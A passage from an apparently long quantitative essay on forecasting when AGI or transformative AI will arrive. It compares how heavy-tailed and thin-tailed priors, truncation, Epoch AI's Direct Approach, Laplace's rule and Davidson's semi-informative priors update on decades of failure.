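| Lognormal (σ = 1) | 43.9% | 130 years | 60 years | 12% |
| Shifted Pareto | 46.2% | 200 years | 130 years | 7% |

All four forecasters now expect a later date than they did in 1956, but the one with the normal prior expects success soon, while the one with the Pareto prior expects it to take more than a century. Their answers differ by a factor of nine even though they agreed on the median, saw the same evidence and updated correctly. We can't tell from the failure which of them is right, because it had a similar probability under each prior, between 34% and 46%.

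The lognormal happens to match the exponential at year 70. Under this lognormal, the median remaining wait falls from 60 years at the start to about 51 after 20 years, returns to 60 at year 70 and reaches 77 at year 140. With the same median but σ = 0.5, the remaining wait at year 70 would be 23 years, and with σ = 2 it would be 185. A forecaster therefore needs to know the spread, as well as that the prior is lognormal, to judge what to conclude from failure.

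### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

Arguments for a heavy tail often start from elapsed time alone. The astrophysicist Richard Gott argued that, without evidence to the contrary, observers should assume that the present is a random moment in the life of whatever they observe. The present then has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of that life, in which case the remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times the age. The present also has an even chance of falling in the first half, so the median remaining life equals the age. For the 70 years without AGI, this gives a median of 70 more years and a 95% range of 1.8 to 2,730 years.

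Gott also had a Bayesian version, which Toby Ord sets out in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). It starts with equal probability on every order of magnitude of the total duration T, so the density is proportional to 1/T. Observing an age of t₀ rules out every shorter duration. Gott then multiplied by another 1/T, because any particular age is less likely to be the one observed when the total duration is longer. The result is a Pareto distribution with α = 1, whose density is proportional to 1/T² and whose survival function is t₀/T.

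Gott tested the method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their 95% intervals. Of the 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper appeared, 94% left office within theirs.

These tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Ord points out that if one samples evenly across a lifetime, the estimate that something will last as long again as it already has is too high half the time and too low half the time for almost anything. This is true even of human lives, though the estimate is terrible for a person of 10 or 90. Good calibration over many cases does not make the estimate accurate for a case the forecaster knows more about.

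The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more basic objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. Gott's rule uses the present age, but Caves argues that once an observer knows it, assuming a random moment of observation adds nothing. Longer-lived things are more likely to still exist when someone looks, and this offsets Gott's second factor of 1/T. The forecaster is left with the original prior, truncated at the present age, so the tail comes entirely from what they believed beforehand. For AI, that prior is log-uniform, which gives no answer without an upper limit. The median remaining wait is 195 years with a limit of 1,000 years, and 767 years with a limit of 10,000.

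The Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted, gives the same tail without assuming a random moment. If the median remaining wait for AGI always equals the time elapsed without it, S(2t) must be half of S(t) for every t, so S(t) is proportional to 1/t. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns signals from alien technology, derives a power law from the similar assumption that the mean remaining life is proportional to age. The choice between mean and median matters. If the mean remaining wait after 70 years is another 70 years, the Pareto distribution has α = 2 and the median remaining wait is only 29 years.

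According to Ord, failure makes a longer wait likely because the forecaster is uncertain about the rate of success. Suppose the yearly rate k is constant but unknown, and the forecaster gives it an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/60. Averaging e^(−kt) over the possible rates gives exactly 60/(60 + t), the shifted Pareto from the comparison. After 70 years of failure, high rates have become unlikely and the mean rate has fallen to 1/130. The forecaster has learned that the problem was probably hard all along, not that it has become harder. Laplace's rule of succession uses the same reasoning.

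The effect fades if the forecaster can rule out very low rates. For instance, someone certain that the chance of success is at least 1% a year could never have a median remaining wait above 69 years.

### Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto

In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) use a Pareto distribution to forecast when researchers will know roughly how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI will arrive.

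One of their justifications is the unknown-rate argument above. Another is dimensional analysis. If the time already spent is the only relevant length of time, any estimate of the time remaining must be a multiple of it. This reasonably describes near-total ignorance, but it stops applying once the forecaster has another timescale, such as one set by the growth rate of compute.

MIRI's *New Paper* reports their practical conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a normal distribution with the same median does. (MIRI is the AI research institute where Fallenstein worked.) This is because, in 1956, the chance of success in the first ten years was 14% under the Pareto prior in the comparison and about 2% under the normal.

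But this holds only when the two distributions have the same median at the time of the decision. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten years is 7% under the heavy-tailed prior and 39% under the thin-tailed one. A heavy-tailed prior therefore supports early preparation when research begins, but after decades of failure it can support less urgency than a thin-tailed one.

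### Measuring the effort in compute

Arguments from elapsed time depend on whether one counts years or compute. Someone who applies Gott's rule to years expects to wait another 70, while someone who applies it to the total compute used so far expects the field to need that much again. With compute growing fivefold a year, the field would use that amount in about five months.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that if the number of observers is growing exponentially, the median observer lives just one doubling before the end, and that this makes the predicted date for AI much earlier.

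Another commenter, in the forum discussion *What's a good probability distribution family*, assumes that the risk from AI is proportional to available compute, with an unknown coefficient, and concludes that the cumulative chance reaches 99% soon after it reaches 50%. If compute grows fivefold a year and the coefficient is known, the gap is about 14 months. If the coefficient instead has the same kind of exponential distribution as the rate k above, the gap is nearly three years. A reply adds that the growth rate is also uncertain, which widens the gap further.

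Ord's results explain why it matters so much whether a prior is over years or compute. The Lindy effect holds even when the hazard grows as a high power of time, provided its scale is uncertain enough. It disappears when the hazard grows exponentially, as it does in human old age. If the chance of success rises in proportion to compute, the hazard for AI has grown exponentially for as long as compute has. A Pareto over years would become more reasonable if compute growth slowed.

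This doesn't make the five-month figure credible. A Pareto over compute with α = 1 gives every further order of magnitude a 90% chance of success, and the failures through many previous orders are strong evidence against that. Matching the 25% chance in the running example requires α = 0.125. The chance then stays at 25% for every further order, while under the lognormal it rises to 35% and then 46%.

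### When an upper bound thins the tail

A Pareto prior describes ignorance about how much compute is required, so it does not suit a forecaster who has good reason to think that a particular amount would be enough. That forecaster's prior should put little probability beyond that amount, and its hazard should rise as developers approach it.

Cotra's evolution anchor, at about 10^41 FLOP, is the most generous bound of this kind. Cotra gave about a 90% chance that this much compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. She thought 75% was defensible but could not see how someone would defend 50% or less. One reason was that AI had already made progress on vision and movement with far less compute than evolution used to produce them. Another was that evolution was probably wasteful. For example, the size of animal populations depended on their habitats, not on what would make the search for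 intelligence most efficient.

A forecaster who accepts such a bound might spread 90% of the probability log-uniformly between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP and leave 10% above. Grok 4's effective compute was about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. If everything up to that point has failed, the chance of success in the next order of magnitude is 7%. If failures continue, that chance rises to 13% at 10^35 FLOP and 35% at 10^40. Starting from 10^29, the probability of success by 10^41 is 86%, compared with 59% under a Pareto distribution with the same 7% chance in every order of magnitude. If 10^41 FLOP also failed, only the 10% above the bound would remain, and the forecaster would have to conclude that the bound was wrong.

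Some people would put the bound much lower. One participant in the discussion of distribution families treats Cotra's whole estimate as an upper limit, which implies a high chance of success with less compute.

A bound on the required compute limits the date only if developers can reach that bound. In this example, if growth stopped for good at 10^35 FLOP, there would be a 57% chance that training never reached the requirement. The distribution over years would then have a heavy tail, even though the distribution over required compute had a thin one.

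### Thin tails at both ends

In the same discussion, another commenter calls the lognormal "a good first guess" but considers its tails too small "at both ends". The commenter suggests alternatives such as the log-logistic, and guesses that the best forecast built from many causes would beat any simple formula by only one or two bits, meaning it would assign two to four times as much probability to what actually happens.

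The comment does not argue for heavier tails, but a good reason to use them is that the standard deviation is itself a guess. Allowing for error in it thickens both tails. Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be one or three orders of magnitude. The chance that the requirement is more than six orders above the median is then 1.1%, and the chance that it is more than six orders below is the same. A single lognormal with the same overall variance gives 0.4% for each.

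The low tail matters most when a forecaster puts the lognormal on years, counted from the present. With a median of 60 years and σ = 1, the chance of success in the first year is about 1 in 50,000. A log-logistic with the same median and the same standard deviation in logarithms gives about 1 in 1,700. No one knows enough about AI to justify the smaller probability. For a prior over compute, past failures have ruled out most of the low tail, so the high tail matters more.

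Recent forecasts suggest that the late tail is heavier than a lognormal's. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by Ord, reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance within about 1 year, 50% within 4 and 90% within about 25. Under a lognormal, the median divided by the 10% point would equal the 90% point divided by the median. For Kokotajlo's forecast, these ratios are about 4 and about 6. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 12 years and an 80% interval from 3 to 100, which gives ratios of 4 and about 8.

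Kokotajlo's figures also imply a hazard that rises and then falls. They give a 28% chance of success during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. Given no success before each term, the chances are 28%, 49% and 35%. A forecaster with this distribution would see failure over the next few years as a sign that success was near, but failure into the mid-2030s as a sign that it might be far away.

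## Two ways to update on failed training runs

The worked examples so far use truncation, which is exactly right only if a run with enough compute always succeeds. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecasting model from 2023, uses a soft update. The two methods can give noticeably different answers from the same prior and the same failures, and the soft update can change the forecast more than truncation does.

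### Truncation

With F as the prior cumulative distribution, a as the largest effective compute tried and c as any larger amount, the truncation formula from the first section is:

P(R ≤ c | failure up to a) = (F(c) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

Suppose the prior is lognormal with a median of 10^29 FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and every run up to 10^25 FLOP has failed. That amount is 1.33 standard deviations below the median, so F(a) is 0.0912 and the failures remove about 9% of the probability. The median rises to 10^29.3 FLOP. The chance that the next tenfold increase succeeds is (0.1587 − 0.0912) / 0.9088, or about 7%.

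A forecaster who started with a median of 10^26 FLOP and the same standard deviation must revise more. The same failures rule out 37% of this forecaster's prior probability and move the median to about 10^27.4. The chance of success within the next tenfold increase in compute is then 21%. The gap between the two forecasters' medians narrows from 3 orders of magnitude to 1.9.

Truncation doesn't change the shape of the distribution above *a*. If the forecaster thought 10^26 FLOP was half as likely as 10^29 before the failure, it is still half as likely afterwards.

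The formula also applies to a prior that mixes several hypotheses, but the forecaster must then update their weights too. A hypothesis should lose weight if it put much of its probability on requirements below a, because it then gave the failure a low probability. Each new weight is proportional to the old weight times the share of that hypothesis's probability that survives. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and truncation removes 30% of one and none of the other. Their weights become 0.35/0.85 and 0.5/0.85, or 41% and 59%. Truncating each hypothesis separately and leaving the weights at 50% would ignore that the second hypothesis predicted the failure better.

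Cotra made this adjustment by judgement when choosing the weights for the biological anchors, and described the evidence as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor. Truncation removed 30% of that anchor's probability, which justifies a factor of only about 1.4, so the published weight of 5% may be slightly too low. The difference hardly affects the forecast because the weight is so small.

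### The objection to a sharp cut

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) considered truncation and rejected it in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the paper behind the Direct Approach. Truncating at 10^25 FLOP makes the probability density jump from zero to a positive value at that point. They argued that most people who saw a run of 10^25 FLOP fall far short of transformative AI would also want to lower the probability of requirements slightly above that amount, but said they knew of no principled way to do this.

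Bayes' rule produces exactly this jump if a run succeeds whenever it has enough compute and failure reveals nothing else. The objection works only if one of those conditions is false. The first may be false because developers may need time to find the right training method even when they have enough compute, so a requirement just below 10^25 could still be correct after a year of failed runs. A lucky choice of method might also succeed with less compute than usual, in which case failure at 10^25 is some evidence against a requirement of 10^26 too. Making a soft update requires estimating both of these chances.

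### How the Direct Approach estimates the requirement

The prior in the Direct Approach comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Barnett and Besiroglu used the law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to a family of language models including one called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If E equals the inherent unpredictability of human text, the rest of the loss measures how much the model's text differs from human text.

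That difference determines how quickly a judge can tell the two apart. An ideal judge who starts at even odds and reads until 90% confident of the answer needs about 1.76 natural-log units of evidence on average. If the model's excess loss is 0.01 per token, each token supplies 0.01 units, so the judge needs about 176 tokens.

People are worse than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divided the evidence from each token by a "slowdown factor". With their median factor of 53, a human expert would need about 9,300 tokens instead of 176. They define a model's "k-performance" as the number of tokens the human judge needs.

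The last step is to choose how high k-performance must be. Epoch AI's central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if experts cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be about as good at the work. Epoch AI therefore based the required k-performance on the length of a scientific manuscript, which averages about 5,600 tokens, and gave it an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

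Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in compute, split optimally between parameters and data, cuts the excess loss by about 30%. The law predicts that a person would need about 600 tokens to recognise that text came from a model trained on 10^25 FLOP. The middle of Epoch AI's range is about 21,000 tokens, 35 times as many. Reaching it takes another ten orders of magnitude of compute, so the median requirement is near 10^35 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

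Because the excess loss follows a power law, the log of the compute requirement increases linearly with the log of k-performance and decreases linearly with the log of the slowdown factor. Both inputs are lognormal, so the requirement is roughly lognormal too. Uncertainty about the scaling law's exponents widens its distribution somewhat.

A tenfold change in either input shifts the compute requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Together, the two input ranges already give the requirement a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's prior for covering more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own prior's 80% interval covers about 18. They argue that theirs would be easier to narrow. Researchers could measure the slowdown factor by paying volunteers to identify machine-written text, then comparing their speed with an ideal judge's.

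### Treating failure as a Poisson process

Barnett and Besiroglu then updated this prior by treating success as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at some average rate. If the rate stays at λ per year, the chance of no event in T years is e^(−λT). In their model, the rate rises as a power of training compute.

Epoch AI fixed the exponent of that power law at 0.3 and described the requirement as the scale at which transformative AI would be expected within a year. The natural way to write this is:

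rate per year = (C / R)^0.3

C is the compute used in the largest training runs, and R is the required compute. On this reading, the chance of success rises gradually with C, with no sudden jump at R. A developer training at R has a 63% chance of success within a year. At a thousandth of R, that chance is 12%, and at a thousand times R, success should take about seven weeks on average.

The record of failure consists of eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. For a requirement of 10^27 FLOP, the expected number of successes in those periods is:

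8 × (10^−10)^0.3 + 2 × (10^−4)^0.3 + 1 × (10^−2)^0.3 = 0.008 + 0.126 + 0.251 = 0.385

The chance of no success is e^(−0.385), or 0.68. The table shows the same calculation for other requirements, and also with an exponent of 1.

| Requirement | Chance of no success, truncation | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0 | 0.002 | about 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
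| 10^30 FLOP | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

This update leaves some probability on a requirement of 10^25 FLOP. It also cuts the weight on a requirement of 10^27 FLOP by about a third before rescaling, even though every run so far has used less than a hundredth of that much compute.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the largest runs. The whole record is equivalent to about 18 months at 10^25 FLOP, and the eight years at 10^17 FLOP contribute only 12 days of that. Unlike truncation, this method takes account of time spent at a given scale. A second year without success at 10^25 FLOP counts as much as the first, whereas under truncation it adds nothing. Counting it equally is reasonable only if the second year gives developers a new chance to succeed, rather than just repeating the same failure.

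Applying both methods to the two priors from the truncation example gives:

| Prior median (standard deviation 3 orders) | Method | New median requirement | Chance of success on moving to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | Truncation | 10^29.3 | 7% |
| 10^29 FLOP | Poisson, exponent 0.3 | 10^29.8 | 15% within a year |
| 10^26 FLOP | Truncation | 10^27.4 | 21% |
| 10^26 FLOP | Poisson, exponent 0.3 | 10^28.1 | 29% within a year |

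The soft update raises the median requirement more than truncation does, because it also lowers the probability of requirements between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP. Yet it gives a higher chance of success at the next step than truncation does. In the Poisson model, a run can succeed with much less compute than the requirement, so a higher requirement doesn't mean an equally late arrival. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore took their final distribution from the chance of success within one year at each amount of compute, rather than directly from the posterior for R.

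Epoch AI assumed a value for the exponent. This choice somewhat affects the new median, although Epoch AI says that the exponent "merely determines the smoothing of the update". With an exponent of 1, the new median in the first example would be 10^29.4, close to the result of truncation. As the exponent rises further, runs below the requirement become almost certain to fail and runs above it almost certain to succeed, so the soft update approaches truncation.

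An exponent of 0.3 seems low because it implies that a developer with one millionth of the required compute still has a 1.6% chance of success each year. If the requirement were 10^31 FLOP, every developer training at GPT-4's scale would have had that chance. A breakthrough in algorithms could conceivably make up a factor of a million, but a forecaster who also models algorithmic progress has already allowed for much of that possibility.

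### Rescaling an upper bound

Separately from any update on failed training runs, the Direct Approach treats its estimate as a soft upper bound on the compute required. Barnett and Besiroglu's reason is that imitating human scientists perfectly may be enough for transformative AI but is probably not necessary. For example, a model can play Go better than any person while playing in a recognisably different style. Developers may also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than training a model to copy researchers.

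To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP by multiplying its distance in orders of magnitude by 5/7. A requirement of 10^32 is seven orders above 10^25, so it becomes 10^30. The prior median of about 10^35 becomes about 10^32, and the standard deviation falls from seven orders to five.

Epoch AI gives a reason for lowering the estimate but does not explain why it uses this particular fraction. It thinks the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models of the current kind remain dominant. The adjustment does not fit that reasoning well at the extremes. The adjustment lowers a requirement of 10^46 FLOP by six orders of magnitude and one of 10^26 FLOP by less than a third of an order of magnitude, and it raises any requirement below 10^25 FLOP.

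The upper bound should be rescaled to an estimate of the actual requirement before updating on failed runs, because the failures are evidence about the requirement rather than the bound. For example, a bound of 10^27 FLOP corresponds to an estimated requirement of about 10^26.4 FLOP. Applying the update to the bound would keep 68% of its weight, whereas applying it to the estimated requirement would keep 56%.

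The "upper bound" may also be too low. DeepMind's researchers fitted the scaling law to ordinary internet text, and scientific text may follow a different law. A paper also covers only the end of a research project and omits most of the failed ideas and all of the hands-on experience in the laboratory. If a model could write convincing papers without being able to do the research behind them, the true requirement could be higher than this bound, and rescaling would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

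### What moved the forecast from 2036 to 2029

The Direct Approach's early default inputs gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050, as Hadshar reports in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A sample run in Epoch AI's *timelines-direct-approach* code repository gives the same median and a 29% chance by 2030. The later published version has a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100.

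No new failure or success explains this change of seven years. Epoch AI introduced the explicit adjustment for the upper bound in July 2023, then revised two growth rates in October:

| Input | 80% interval before October 2023 | 80% interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending on the largest run | 34% to 91% a year | 146% to 246% a year |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year | 0.24 to 0.78 |

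The change in spending was much larger. The midpoint of the range for spending growth rose from about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to almost 0.5. Epoch AI had based the old range on the largest training runs, but decided that the trend across all significant runs was a better guide. The technical appendix still contains the older spending figures, so anyone who rebuilds the model from it will get later dates than the published ones.

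Hadshar's comparison shows how much these inputs matter. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. Hadshar put their median forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the Direct Approach and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Source of the inputs | Growth in spending, per year | Median arrival | Chance by 2050 |
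|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early version | 34% to 91% | 2036 | 70% |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 2052 | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 2065 | 38% |

Growth in spending was the biggest cause of the differences, and the tournament's spending forecasts have proved inaccurate. The superforecasters expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million.

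The forecasters' direct estimates were much lower than the probabilities the model produced from their inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. The survey question was about a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak, while the model requires only that someone has enough compute to train the system.

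Outside testers of the interactive model changed the estimate of the requirement instead, starting from a version with a median of 2033. Raising both ends of the range for k-performance tenfold, as if a model had to imitate ten papers in a row, moved the median to 2057. The median moved to 2076 when they assumed that human judges were only two to five times slower than an ideal judge. Changes in the opposite direction had much less effect, and no combination they tried gave a median earlier than 2025, because the update on failure removes most of the low requirements whatever the prior.

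The scaling law is another weak point. Epoch AI researchers later tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and got different constants. With these, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss by about 34% instead of 30%. Putting the new constants into a notebook version of the model lowers the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moves the median date from 2054 to 2044. The notebook uses different default inputs, so its dates are not comparable with 2029 or 2036. Still, this small correction moved the date more than the choice between truncation and a soft update usually would.

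### Mixing physical and effective compute

Both methods compare the compute of past runs with the required compute, so both figures must use the same base year for algorithms. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the required compute has a median of 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Grok 4's 5×10^26 physical FLOP is equivalent to about 1.2×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

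Truncating the prior at the physical figure removes 22% of it and gives a new median of 10^29.8. Truncating at the effective figure, which is correct, removes 51% and gives a median of 10^31.1. A forecaster who used the physical figure would think developers were less than one order of magnitude from the median requirement, when the correct distance is two orders of magnitude.

This error shows up when the forecaster compares the wrongly truncated distribution with effective compute. The distribution puts 37% of its probability on requirements that Grok 4 has already met, even though it is supposed to assume failure so far. A soft update can leave a little probability there, but a large amount usually means that the units do not match.

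The opposite mistake is to state the requirement in terms of today's algorithms and then truncate the prior at a figure for effective compute since 2020. In this example, that would remove 51% of the prior, but the failure justifies removing only 22%.

The Direct Approach may have a mild version of the problem. Its requirement assumes 2023 algorithms, but its record of failure includes two earlier years at 10^23 FLOP. If that figure counts physical compute, the effective compute in 2023 terms was lower. Dividing it by 27, to account for algorithms improving threefold a year for three years, would reduce the whole record from the equivalent of about 18 months at 10^25 FLOP to 14.

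### Counting the same failure twice

Updating on failed training runs is correct only if the prior does not already reflect them. Truncating the prior twice at the same amount of compute is harmless, because the first truncation already removed all the probability below that amount. But a forecaster who updates by intuition and then by formula counts the same failures twice.

A forecaster who starts from the prior with a median of 10^26 FLOP correctly raises the median to 10^27.4 after failure at 10^25. A year later, the forecaster writes down a new lognormal with that median and the old standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, then truncates the part below 10^25. This raises the median again, to 10^28.2, although no new run has failed.

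A soft update lacks this protection even when the forecaster keeps the exact posterior, because applying it twice squares every entry in the likelihood column. A requirement of 10^27 FLOP would keep 46% of its weight instead of 68%. In the example with a prior median of 10^29, the second update would raise the median by another third of an order of magnitude.

The best protection against counting the same failures twice is a prior based on something other than the record of AI training. Cotra's distributions before the update are fairly independent of that record, since they rest mostly on brains, genomes and evolution. Cotra's final weights already account for the probability lost to failures up to 2020, so someone who uses them should not reduce the lifetime anchor for those failures again, though later failures are new evidence.

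The Direct Approach is harder to judge. Epoch AI polled its own staff in 2023 for the required k-performance and the slowdown factor, and they knew that no existing model was transformative. If they avoided answers that implied otherwise, the Poisson update partly counted the same evidence twice. They can't have avoided such answers entirely, because their median inputs and ranges still imply about a 7% probability that the requirement is below 10^25 FLOP.

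### Models whose effects are not yet visible

Truncation also assumes that everyone would know about a success at once, but the effects of transformative AI could take years to appear. If they take two years, the absence of effects today shows only that runs from two years ago were too small. If effective compute has also been growing by one order of magnitude a year, the forecaster in the example with 2020 algorithms should truncate at about 10^27.1 FLOP instead of Grok 4's 10^29.1. The median requirement is then 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^31.1, and there is a 34% chance that a run of Grok 4's size is already enough.

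A fixed delay of two years is too crude, since people would probably notice some signs earlier. A soft update instead gives each past run a probability v that its success, if it had succeeded, would be visible by now. A run that reached the requirement would then have a 1 − v chance of showing no success yet. Setting v to 1 for runs at least two years older than Grok 4 and to one half for later ones reduces the 34% to 20%.

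This soft update is easier to defend than a Poisson process with an assumed exponent, because people can investigate v by checking how quickly companies adopted earlier models and how well tests soon after training predicted later use. For AGI, which developers can test for directly, v should rise towards one within months. For transformative AI, the most recent and largest runs should count least as failures, even though truncation depends entirely on the largest run.

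## Counting failed trials: Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

Truncation and soft updates both start from a prior over the compute requirement. A forecaster with no good estimate of the requirement can instead treat AI research as a series of trials, count the failures, and estimate the chance that the next trial succeeds. A trial is a unit of effort that could have succeeded, such as a year of research.

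### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His answer assumes that each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any trials.

The same reasoning works for a run of failures. If p is the true chance of success, n failures in a row have a probability of (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of p is then proportional to (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under that posterior, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

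∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

The result is the same as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the count began. Without these two "virtual" observations, dividing successes by trials would give a chance of zero after any number of failures.

Davidson applied the rule to AGI, with the extra condition that the system must cost no more than a person doing the same work. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, 64 years had failed by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance that all of the next 16 years would fail was

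65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

### Two faults in the rule

Before any research has happened, n is zero and the rule gives a probability of 1/2. Someone who used it at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. People already knew then that ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The later failures reduce the excess optimism but do not remove it, because failed trials are the only evidence that lowers the probability under this rule.

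The forecast also depends on the length of a trial. If a trial is two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%. If it is a month, the chance rises to 99%. The length matters most when few trials have passed. For a forecast made in 2020, switching from years to months leaves the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want to estimate the chance of another ten years without one. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, or 11/21. They use the same data and the same rule, but their priors differ. Before observing the region, Ada would have given an earthquake-free decade a chance of 1/2, and Byron 1/11.

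If the seismologists divide the decade into k periods, the answer is (k + 1)/(2k + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the periods get shorter. In general, after a time T without success, the limit gives this chance of no success in a further time t:

(1 + t/T)^(−1) = T/(T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil explain the formula with a Poisson process whose average rate λ is unknown. The prior density of λ has to be proportional to 1/λ so that the answer doesn't depend on the unit of time. With no successes yet, that prior puts so much weight on rates near zero that it implies success will never come. Adding one virtual success solves this. The posterior density of λ becomes T × e^(−λT), and averaging e^(−λt) over it gives T/(T + t), the same Pareto tail as in Gott's argument.

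For AGI, after 64 years of failure, the chance of another 16 years of failure is 64/80, so the chance of success by 2036 is again 20%. At the end of 2026, after 70 years of failure and with ten years to go, the chance of success by 2036 is 12.5%.

The new formula doesn't depend on units, but it still favours early success because, as Sevilla and Erdil warn, the virtual success makes very low rates unlikely by assumption. Their rule is therefore a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, unless the observation period is long enough to outweigh that reason. The choice of prior also matters less as successes accumulate. In their example of large earthquakes in Chile, the time-invariant rule and the ordinary one differ by 14 percentage points with three recorded earthquakes, but by only 5 points with 14 earthquakes. AGI has no recorded successes, so the choice of prior matters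 for much longer.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's solution is to base the prior on how long other ambitious projects have taken. The result is "semi-informative" because it uses this kind of general evidence but nothing about how AI systems work or how good they are. It has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial, judged before any effort.
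- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how slowly the estimated chance falls as failures accumulate.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition says what one trial is.

Laplace's rule is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2, one virtual success, a start date of 1956 and one-year trials.

Mathematically, Davidson replaces the uniform prior over p with a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1. It works as if the forecaster had already seen v successes and f failures, so the first-trial probability is 1/N = v/(v + f). After n real failures, the expected chance of success on the next trial is

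v/(v + f + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

The more virtual successes (v) the prior assumes, the less each failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 a year and a century passes without success. The estimate falls to 1/110 a year if v is 10, 1/200 if v is 1, 1/300 if v is 0.5 and 1/1,100 if v is 0.1. If the true chance were 1% a year, a century of failure would still have a probability of 37%, which makes it only mildly surprising. Davidson therefore thinks the estimate should fall noticeably but not elevenfold, as it does when v is 0.1, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

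### From failed years to a forecast

With v = 1, the chance that the next trial fails after n failures is 1 − 1/(N + n), or (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The chance that the next m trials all fail is the product

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

(N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

When n is zero, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is one half. With one trial a year and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait is therefore 299 years from the start.

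Davidson's central estimate is N = 300. With n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of failure through 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of success by then is 4.2%. If we count GPT-6 Astra as a failure, n is 70 and m is 10 at the end of 2026. The chance of failure through 2036 is then 369/379, so the chance of success is 2.6%.

Almost all of this fall comes from the shorter window. A ten-year forecast made in 2020 would have been 2.7%. The six extra years of failure account for the remaining 0.04 percentage points, because they barely lower the chance of success in a task expected to take about three centuries.

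The same calculation for other first-trial probabilities gives:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2026 | Chance per year after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 1/72 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 1/120 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 1/170 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1/370 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1/1,070 |

Failures lower a forecaster's estimate by a larger percentage when the estimate started higher. Seventy failures cut the estimated yearly chance of success by 97% for someone who started from Laplace's 1/2, but by only 7% for someone who started from 1/1000.

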